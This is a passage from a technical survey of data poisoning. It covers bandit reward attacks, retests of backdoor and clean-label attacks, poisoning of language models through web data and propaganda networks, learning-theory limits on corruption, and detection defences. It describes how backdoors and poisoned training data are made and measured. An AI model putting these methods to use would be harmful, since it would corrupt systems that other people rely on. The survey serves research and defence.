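where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_K$ are the average rewards the algorithm has seen so far. The margin $\beta$ allows for random variation and shrinks as the algorithm tries $K$ more often. Option $K$ now looks best, so the algorithm picks it nearly every time and the attacker rarely has to intervene.

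One common algorithm usually chooses the option that looks best, but with a small probability it chooses at random. If that probability in round $t$ is $1/t$, the algorithm makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds, and with two options about half of those are $K$ anyway. The total change to the rewards therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the attacker raised the rewards for $K$ instead, it would have to change the reward in almost every round. In a simulation with two options, the algorithm chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without the attack.

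The attacker in this study sees every choice and can change a reward by any amount. This fits someone inside the system that collects the feedback better than an outsider who generates fake clicks, since a click can only be present or absent. Jun and colleagues note that limited or yes-or-no rewards would need a new analysis.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to algorithms designed for rewards that an opponent may choose. These algorithms are good at finding the option that has given the highest rewards, even if an attacker has altered the rewards to make it look best. The paper proves that an attacker can make any algorithm guaranteed to find that option choose the target in almost every round. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the algorithm chooses something else falls towards zero, as does the average change the attacker makes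 to the rewards per round. The paper also proves a matching lower limit on how much an attacker must change the rewards without knowing which algorithm the victim uses.

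## How realistic the experiments are and what has been observed

Researchers staged almost all of the attacks described so far, using models and datasets they chose. Those choices strongly affect the results, and some published success rates fall sharply under ordinary training conditions. People have tried to poison models outside the laboratory, but there is little evidence that they have succeeded.

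### Retesting attacks under common conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) retested four attacks on image classifiers. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack both make a network misclassify one chosen image. The other two are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images to make them hard to recognise, then adds a small patch that the network learns to rely on. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives normal-looking training images nearly the same features as images with a patch, so the patch never appears in the training set.

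The group first reproduced each attack's original set-up, but with 100 trials and randomly chosen images. The success rates ranged from 69% to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time:

- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, as most developers do, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the polytope attack from 88% to 19%.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor's inventors had tested it on a variant of AlexNet, an old network design. On ResNet-18 its success rate fell from 69% to 18%.
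- When the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's, feature collision, the polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor all succeeded less than 20% of the time.
- Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target photograph was flipped left to right.

Some of the original experiments used the same images to pretrain and retrain the victim model, which rarely happens in practice. Some "clean-label" poisoned images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

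Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran all the attacks under the same rules. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one test, the victim model retrained only its last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, it trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original set-up | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | From scratch |
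|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

The lowest success rates are hard to distinguish from what would happen without an attack. If a clean network misclassifies 9% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will give 1% of targets the attacker's label by chance. The newer attacks did better. With 250 poisoned images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32% against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

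The rules may also be too strict in limiting visible changes. That limit makes sense when people check the images, but nobody looks through a dataset of several billion. As Carlini and colleagues point out, attacks on such datasets don't need to be so well hidden.

### What a sound experiment reports

These results suggest several things that a realistic test of an attack should include.

- **A route into the data.** The attacker needs some way to get the samples into the training set, and the test should count the samples that deletion, filtering and deduplication would remove.
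- **The budget as a count.** A percentage alone is not enough. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent trend.
- **Training from scratch**, unless real victims would start from a public model. For language models, the test should also include realistic post-training.
- **Several training runs and random targets.** With $N$ independent trials and a success rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At a rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points for ten trials and 5 points for 100. The original polytope experiments used 50 trials, all with the same two classes and the same pretrained models.
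- **Unknown victim settings**, including the network design, the optimiser and any random changes to the images.
- **A defender who responds.** A developer who knows about an attack can build a filter for it, as happened with Nightshade. The attacker can then adapt to the filter.
- **A clean model for comparison**, to measure how often the "attack" succeeds by chance.

The recent work on language models meets some of these standards. Souly and colleagues counted documents and repeated every run, but they placed the poison in the training set themselves. Graf and colleagues only simulated their web comments, and most of Hu and colleagues' results came from single runs. None of these studies followed poison from a live website to a finished model. Doing so would contaminate data that other people use, so future studies probably won't do it either.

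### What practitioners report

Companies seem to fear poisoning more often than they encounter it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, the most common answer, and four chose backdoors. Only three said they secured their machine learning systems. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first partly because Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, was notorious.

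In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only two respondents described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A third respondent reported that too many samples of one malware family had made a malware detector worse, which looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

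The survey can't show how common poisoning is, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and a company whose model has a well-hidden backdoor would not know to report it. The answers are more useful for explaining who is exposed. Among respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach their training data. That is a good reason for a company that trains on its own clinical studies, but it doesn't apply to a developer that trains on the open web.

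Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that a real one would rarely have. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on the security of language models and found that in three of them the researchers had themselves trained on internet data without checking its integrity, and in 17 more they probably had. None of these papers discussed the risk of poisoning.

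### Tay, spam reports and expired domains

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as a chatbot that would learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is a doubtful example of data poisoning, though probably the most famous one. Users could make it post a sentence by telling it to repeat after them, which requires no learning. Microsoft has not published enough about Tay's design to show whether the other messages came from changed weights, stored conversations or something else.

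Google says that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale efforts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". This is label flipping, since the filter learns from users' reports. Google has not published figures on how much the reports changed the filter, if at all.

To look for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images from those in the original dataset. They had the original images for CC-3M, so they could check every domain that hosted more than ten. When they compared images by visual similarity, they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement for every image. When they compared exact files, they found two more, but the owners had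 only let their registrations lapse and re-encoded their images.

The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images differed at least slightly from the originals, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack before that date unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed among so many harmless changes. The search also happened before the paper made the method widely known.

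### Search results or training data

Most reported cases since 2025 involve chatbots that search the web. Such a chatbot can repeat a planted claim without any change to its weights. News reports often call this poisoned training data.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Google's Gemini app was repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain and release large models that quickly, so the chatbot almost certainly found the page through search rather than in its training data.

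Timing is one way to tell whether a model learned a claim in training or found it through web search. Researchers can also turn off web search and ask again, or take down the page containing the claim and see whether it disappears from the answers.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst, an organisation that monitors the network, has counted more than 15 million articles in 47 languages since June 2023, with about 18,000 new ones a day, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). The French government agency VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea that the European Union sanctioned in July 2025.

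In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network deliberately targets chatbots rather than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

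In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) suggested data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. They put 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's own or ones that closely matched a Pravda story. Prompts about broad claims that the press had widely debunked produced none. The group also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

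This pattern could arise with or without deliberate manipulation, although Alyukov and colleagues took it as evidence against manipulation. An operator that publishes thousands of stories nobody else covers will fill data voids, and chatbots will then cite its sites mostly in answers to obscure questions. The group also notes that someone can create a data void on purpose.

Studies from 2026 also disagree about how often chatbots repeat Russian claims:

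- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics without mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. But many of these answers questioned the claim, and only about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented it as true.
- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly refuted them.
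- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, generated questions automatically from both Russian propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, as they explain in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the propaganda, even when the question was about it, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions.

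The results vary so widely mainly because the studies asked different questions. The 70% figure is a fair measure of what happens when someone asks about a topic that only Russian state outlets cover. Greene and Shapiro's lower figure is a better guide to what most people will see.

None of these audits shows that the network changed a model's weights, and some of the evidence clearly points to search results as the source. For example, when GDI asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude cited state media reports published only weeks earlier, in July 2026. GDI also blocked 191 sites for 34 answers, which almost eliminated those sites from Claude's search results, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites, or the questions may have suggested them, but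 the test was too small to tell.

Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent than the audits do, though for a different Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The files describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through websites that resemble Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites for Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them. The files do not show whether any model learned from the pages.

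### From web archives into model weights

Articles from the Pravda network have reached Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, and developers filter them before training, so these counts do not show that any model trained on the articles.

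To test whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open model without post-training, had memorised an article, DFRLab gave it the first sentence and checked whether it continued with the rest. This could not work for most Pravda articles, because the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

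The same test found nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab took this to mean that a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee its use in training. That is true, but a model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the test can confirm that a model trained on an article but can't rule it out.

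*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), provides much stronger evidence that mass publication can change models. It compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, and the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the dataset.

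Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same topics and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect.

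Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3% to 10% of the time, so they had probably trained on that media too. Waight and colleagues also report on their project page that human raters found commercial models' Chinese answers more favourable to China than their English answers in 75.3% of comparisons. Some of that difference could come from ordinary Chinese writing rather than state media, and the group acknowledges that each of its results has other possible explanations.

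This is not data poisoning as defined here, since the Chinese government was trying to influence readers and probably was not targeting models. Waight and colleagues call the influence so far indirect and unintentional. But a government that did want to influence models could use the same method if it could publish on a similar scale.

### Organised poisoning in 2026

Opponents of AI have begun to organise their own campaigns. Poison Fountain, the service that supplies websites with faulty text and code for AI crawlers, started in January 2026. According to its website, its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Shortly after the launch, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

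A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim for a time. The AI was more likely summarizing search results than repeating its training data, because the claim appeared soon after the posts and later disappeared, although AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" it. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

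Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such groups do much the same thing as companies that write web pages to get their brands into AI answers. Companies have more reason to keep doing it because they only need to change search results, whereas a group that wants to damage the models has to get its text past the developers' filters and into the training data.

Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain or the Reddit group changed a trained model. The filter tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of Poison Fountain's material could enter training sets with weak filters, but they do not show that it would do any harm there. Its errors are varied, and a much larger amount of correct code would dilute them. A single distinctive false claim would be easier to trace. If a model repeated the claim with web search turned off, and a similar model trained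 without the posts did not, that would be good evidence of successful poisoning.

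## What learning theory proves about contaminated data

Learning theorists can prove that a training method withstands every attack, or that no method could, but they first have to define exactly what the attacker may do. An experiment can only show whether a particular attack beats a particular method.

### Models of corruption

Most of the theory uses one of three definitions. In each of them, $\varepsilon$ is the share of corrupted data.

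- **Huber's mixture.** In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber modelled each sample as a draw from $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and $Q$ can be anything.
- **Malicious noise.** In 1985 Leslie Valiant let an adversary replace each example, with probability $\varepsilon$, by any input with any label. The adversary may take earlier examples into account.
- **Nasty noise**, also called strong contamination. The adversary sees the whole clean sample first, then chooses which examples to replace.

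In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning. Under noise, the adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random, whereas a poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a budget. Nasty noise is therefore the noise model closest to poisoning, and it fits an attacker who can edit a stored dataset. The other two models better fit an attacker who can only post web pages, because that attacker can't choose which honest samples to remove.

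### The limit on tolerable noise

Suppose a developer wants a classifier with an error rate below $\alpha$. Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that no learning method can guarantee this if the rate of malicious noise is

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The proof uses only two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and two candidate rules that agree on $u$ and disagree on $v$. Let $\alpha$ be 5%, and let $v$ make up 5% of clean data. Among 1,000 clean samples, about 950 are $u$ and 50 are $v$. The adversary adds 50 copies of $v$ with the wrong label, which is 4.8% of the total. The learner now sees $v$ equally often with each label, and would see the same data if the other rule were true. It has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 5%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

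If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is corrupted, the best error a learner can guarantee is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is barely more than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. A learner can get close to this by searching for the model that disagrees with the fewest samples, as long as some available model fits the clean data perfectly. The Gradient Canceling attack showed that real training can do much worse. This is partly because real training minimises a smooth loss, which extreme samples can distort, instead of the number of mistakes.

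Random labelling errors are far less harmful. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, a model with true error $R$ disagrees with a share $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)R$ of them. With 30% of labels flipped, a model with 5% error disagrees with 32% of the labels and one with 10% error disagrees with 34%, so the better model still disagrees with fewer labels. Diochnos shows that the learner needs more data by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 6.25 in this example. Diochnos also shows that the problem gets no harder if an adversary can choose whether to flip each randomly selected label. The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof is more powerful because it can concentrate all its samples on $v$.

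A learner can also randomise its predictions. If it flips a coin whenever it sees $v$, its expected error in the example is 2.5% whichever rule is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves how much randomising helps in general and settles a question open since 1999. The table leaves out terms that vanish with more data.

| Adversary | Best error, fixed predictions | Best error, randomised predictions |
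|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | $\tfrac12\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Nasty noise | $2\varepsilon$ | $1.5\,\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon$ if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs |
| Nasty noise, labels only | $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Fixed predictions do nearly as well as randomised ones when no single input makes up much of the data, as is usually the case with photographs or long texts.

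Most of these results assume unlimited computing time or a fast way to find the best-fitting model, and often no such fast way exists. But Kearns and Li found a general method that runs efficiently. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), it turns any efficient learner that needs $s$ clean examples into one that tolerates a noise rate of about $\log(s)/s$, or roughly 0.1% for $s=10{,}000$. At that rate, about one in every 10,000 batches of 10,000 examples contains no noise, so the learner can train on many batches and keep the model that tests best.

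For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, the tolerable corruption rate for arbitrary input distributions was about $\alpha/d$, which allows one corrupted sample in 100,000 when $\alpha=1\%$ and $d=1{,}000$. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) notes that nobody improved on this rate for many years. Later algorithms came within a constant factor of Kearns and Li's limit, but only for well-behaved input distributions.

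Seeing the sample first can also matter more when computing time is limited. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that if efficient learning must work for every input distribution, a method that handles malicious noise can be converted into one that handles the same rate of nasty noise, with extra error of about $\varepsilon$. If the learner only has to handle one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption, so for some problems efficient learners can tolerate 100 or 1,000 times as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

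### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

As in federated learning, the median is much safer than the average when some values are extreme. Suppose clean values follow a bell curve and an attacker places 1% of the data far to the right. The median of the mixture is then the point below which $0.5/0.99$, or 50.5%, of the clean values lie. That point is only 0.013 standard deviations from the true centre.

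The protection weakens in high dimensions. If each sample has 10,000 coordinates, an attacker can make the poisoned samples extreme in all of them. Each coordinate's median then moves by about 0.0127 standard deviations, for a total distance of $0.0127\times\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 1.3 standard deviations. The attack on federated learning in "A Little Is Enough" also relied on small shifts in many weights at once.

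Discarding samples far from the centre doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary sample is about 100 standard deviations from the mean, because its small deviations in each dimension add up. An attacker who controls 1% of the samples can place them all at that distance in a single direction. They are then no farther from the mean than ordinary samples, but together they shift it by about 1 standard deviation.

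Statisticians knew of estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension, but computing them took far too long. In 2016 Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues presented an efficient alternative in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another method the same year, with an error that grows very slowly with the dimension. The filtering algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows when clean data have variance 1 in every direction:

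1. Compute the mean of the samples and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove samples that lie unusually far out in that direction, and start again.

Step 2 is safe because poison can't move the mean much without raising the variance. To shift the mean by $\delta$ in some direction, a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples must lie $\delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds about

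$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance there. With 1% poison, a shift of 0.1 doubles the variance, and the shift of 1 in the example above multiplies it by about 100. The removal rule in step 3 discards more poisoned samples than clean ones on average, so the loop ends before it has thrown away much good data.

For bell-shaped data, the final error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ in any dimension. At 1% contamination, that expression is about 0.02. The number of samples needed still grows with the dimension, and the algorithm needs the variance of the clean data as an input. With only an upper limit on that variance, the guarantee weakens to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.1 at 1% contamination.

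### From means to trained models

SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same test to model training. Poison affects training through the average gradient, so SEVER looks for samples that distort it. It trains a model on all the data, computes each sample's gradient at the final parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes the samples with the largest components in that direction and retrains.

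If the clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, SEVER finds parameters at which the average gradient on clean data is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a loss with a single minimum, such as that of a linear classifier, this can be turned into a bound on the loss. A neural network can have small gradients at a poor solution, so the guarantee is much less informative for neural networks.

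In a spam-filtering experiment with 1% of the training data poisoned, SEVER had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. The error without poison was 3%. SEVER's guarantee covers only average loss, and a handful of samples aimed at one email may barely change the variance of the gradients.

### Attacks on one chosen input

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, analysed an attacker who can replace $b$ of the $n$ training samples after seeing the test input. If $b/n$ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, any class of models that can be learned from clean data can still be learned. If $b/n$ stays fixed, the attacker can push the error rate towards 100% for some problems, including linear classification in high dimensions.

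*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that if some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, $d$ is about the number of input features.

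The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can use the whole budget on the data that matters to one input. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe a problem with $d$ unrelated inputs that each supply $1/d$ of the samples. With 100 such inputs and 100,000 samples, each input has about 1,000. A budget of 0.5% is 500 samples, enough to relabel half of those for any one input, so that the learner can do no better than chance on that input. An attacker trying to raise average error with the same budget could do this to only one input in 100. The limit that Jagielski and colleagues proved for subpopulation attacks rests on similar reasoning.

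For these targeted error rates, the attacker chooses new poisoned data for each test input. An error rate of 10% means that an attacker who is given a random input succeeds 10% of the time, not that one poisoned dataset produces a model that is wrong on 10% of inputs.

Hanneke and colleagues reach the best rate by splitting the data into about $7\varepsilon n$ parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. If the attacker can corrupt 100 of 100,000 samples, this gives 700 models trained on about 143 samples each. The attacker can affect at most 100 models but needs about 350 wrong votes, so the attack fails unless about 250 of the 600 untouched models are already wrong. Certified defences use the same kind of vote count to give guarantees for particular trained models. The drawback of splitting the data is that each model is trained on very little of it, and a class with a larger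 $d$ needs more data to learn well.

The problem becomes harder when no model fits the clean data perfectly. Suppose an input's label is as random as a coin toss, so even the best prediction is wrong half the time, and a learner predicts whichever side came up more often in 10,000 past tosses. The number of heads is usually within 150 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can almost always put the wrong side in the majority by altering about 150 tosses, or 1.5% of the data. This raises the error from 50% to nearly 100%.

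The attacker has much less to exploit when the learner's chance of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads in the data. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, with this kind of randomisation, the best achievable excess error is about $\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner can achieve this error even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

Gao and colleagues also ran attacks on real datasets and found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, were often more vulnerable. They suggest that models that fit individual samples closely are easier to mislead about one input. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to discourage such close fitting, did not help.

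All these theorems concern error on inputs from the clean distribution. A backdoor trigger may never occur in that distribution, so the theorems don't limit what a model does when an input contains one. They are therefore consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can create a backdoor.

### When every label is correct

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add unlimited samples but required every label to be correct. Such an attacker can't raise average error much, because a model that fits all the data also fits every original sample, and models that fit enough original samples are nearly always accurate.

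An attacker can still make a learner mislabel a chosen input, even if the overall error stays small. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is negative, but the learner assumes that one interval may be positive. It labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative sample. With 99 random samples, it mislabels the largest of the 100 gaps, which covers about 5% of the range. To make it mislabel a chosen number, the attacker adds correctly labelled samples to all the other gaps until the gap around that number is the longest. This works for every number that is not a training sample. A learner that picks the shortest interval consistent with the data would be safe from this attack.

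For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learning method is safe if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there is a gap between the classes, safe methods exist, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the dimension. A support vector machine can need exponentially many samples even when the attacker adds only one poisoned example.

Defence becomes feasible again if the attacker can add at most $N$ samples. Blum and colleagues showed that about $dN/\alpha$ training samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are then enough to keep the share of attackable inputs below $\alpha$. Some classes of models need that many. With $n$ training samples, the error is about $dN/n$, or $d\,\varepsilon$, which is the same rate that Hanneke and colleagues found for attackers who can change samples and labels freely. In the worst case, checking that labels are correct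 therefore gives little protection against a targeted attack.

### A power law for general damage

For language models, the work of Halder and colleagues connects contamination theory to measurements of general damage. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding documents in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or a French translation. They ignored the trigger's effect and measured only how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

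$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

Smooth theory predicts $a=2$, and Halder and colleagues proved that it cannot produce a fractional exponent. If the loss is smooth enough to be written as a power series and the clean optimum is well defined, the damage is also a power series in $\varepsilon$, with only whole powers. Stopping training before the optimum can add a term with $a=1$, but not one with a fractional exponent. At least one of these assumptions must therefore fail in real models.

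Their explanation involves heavy-tailed data, in which rare samples carry much of the information. They solved a simplified regression problem where the size $U$ of a clean sample exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-q}$ and the learner caps each sample's influence at $\tau$. A low cap discards information from rare clean samples, while a high one gives the poison more influence. With plenty of data per parameter, the damage is proportional to

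$$\big(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\big)^2$$

for constants $A$ and $B$. The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, which gives $a=2-2/q$.

If the amount of data per parameter stays fixed while the poison becomes rare, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ instead. Each poisoned sample then affects a parameter with too few clean samples to outweigh it. For $q=2$ the exponent is 0.5 rather than 1, so halving the poison cuts the damage by only 29% rather than 50%. Halder and colleagues proved both results for the simplified problem and confirmed them in simulations.

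Applying the theory to language models requires assumptions. Halder and colleagues treat limited training time as the cap, because training ends before a model has learned the directions in which its loss changes slowly. They assume that the learning times of these directions are heavy-tailed, and measurements on one model with 168 million parameters support this. They also assume that the poison's influence follows a power law across these directions and that training stops near the point where the competing effects balance. Other mechanisms might produce a similar curve.

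Their experiments used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies. They warn that the law may not hold for very small $\varepsilon$, so it would be risky to use it to estimate the general damage from a few hundred documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

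## Finding and removing poisoned samples

Data sanitization means looking for poisoned samples and deleting them before training. Most detectors, such as SEVER, score each sample by how unusual it looks and remove the highest-scoring ones. They differ in what they compare the sample with and in what the developer must know beforehand.

### Comparing a sample with its class and its neighbours

The simplest detector averages the features $\phi(x)$ of all samples in a class and removes the samples farthest from that average. The developer needs labels and a network to compute the features, and must decide how many samples to remove.

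*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing each training image's label with those of its neighbours. The method finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. It is suited to detecting feature collision and convex polytope attacks, which place poisoned images close to the target in feature space. For example, a poisoned dog picture with the features of a fish has mostly fish for neighbours, so the method removes it.

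Peri and colleagues ran 16 feature-collision attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 50 poisoned images. The vote removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Removing the 1% of each class farthest from its centre removed 395 of the poisoned images, probably because unusual clean images took up about half of that 1%. Against the polytope attack, both methods removed almost all the poisoned images, but the distance method also removed 9.1% of the clean images, compared with 4.3% for the vote.

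The vote works reliably when $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned images, because the poisoned images then cannot form a majority among one another's neighbours. The developer does not know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. They also suggest duplicating the images in small classes, because otherwise the target's class may have too few members to outvote the poison. *Bullseye Polytope* found that poisoned images usually escaped removal when they outnumbered the target's class. In one of its experiments, only a $k$ above 150 stopped the attack completely, and this removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

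### Measuring the effect of removal

Another approach is to retrain the model without a given sample and check whether the loss on a set of trusted examples falls. The influence estimate described earlier, with its sign reversed, approximates the resulting change in loss without retraining.

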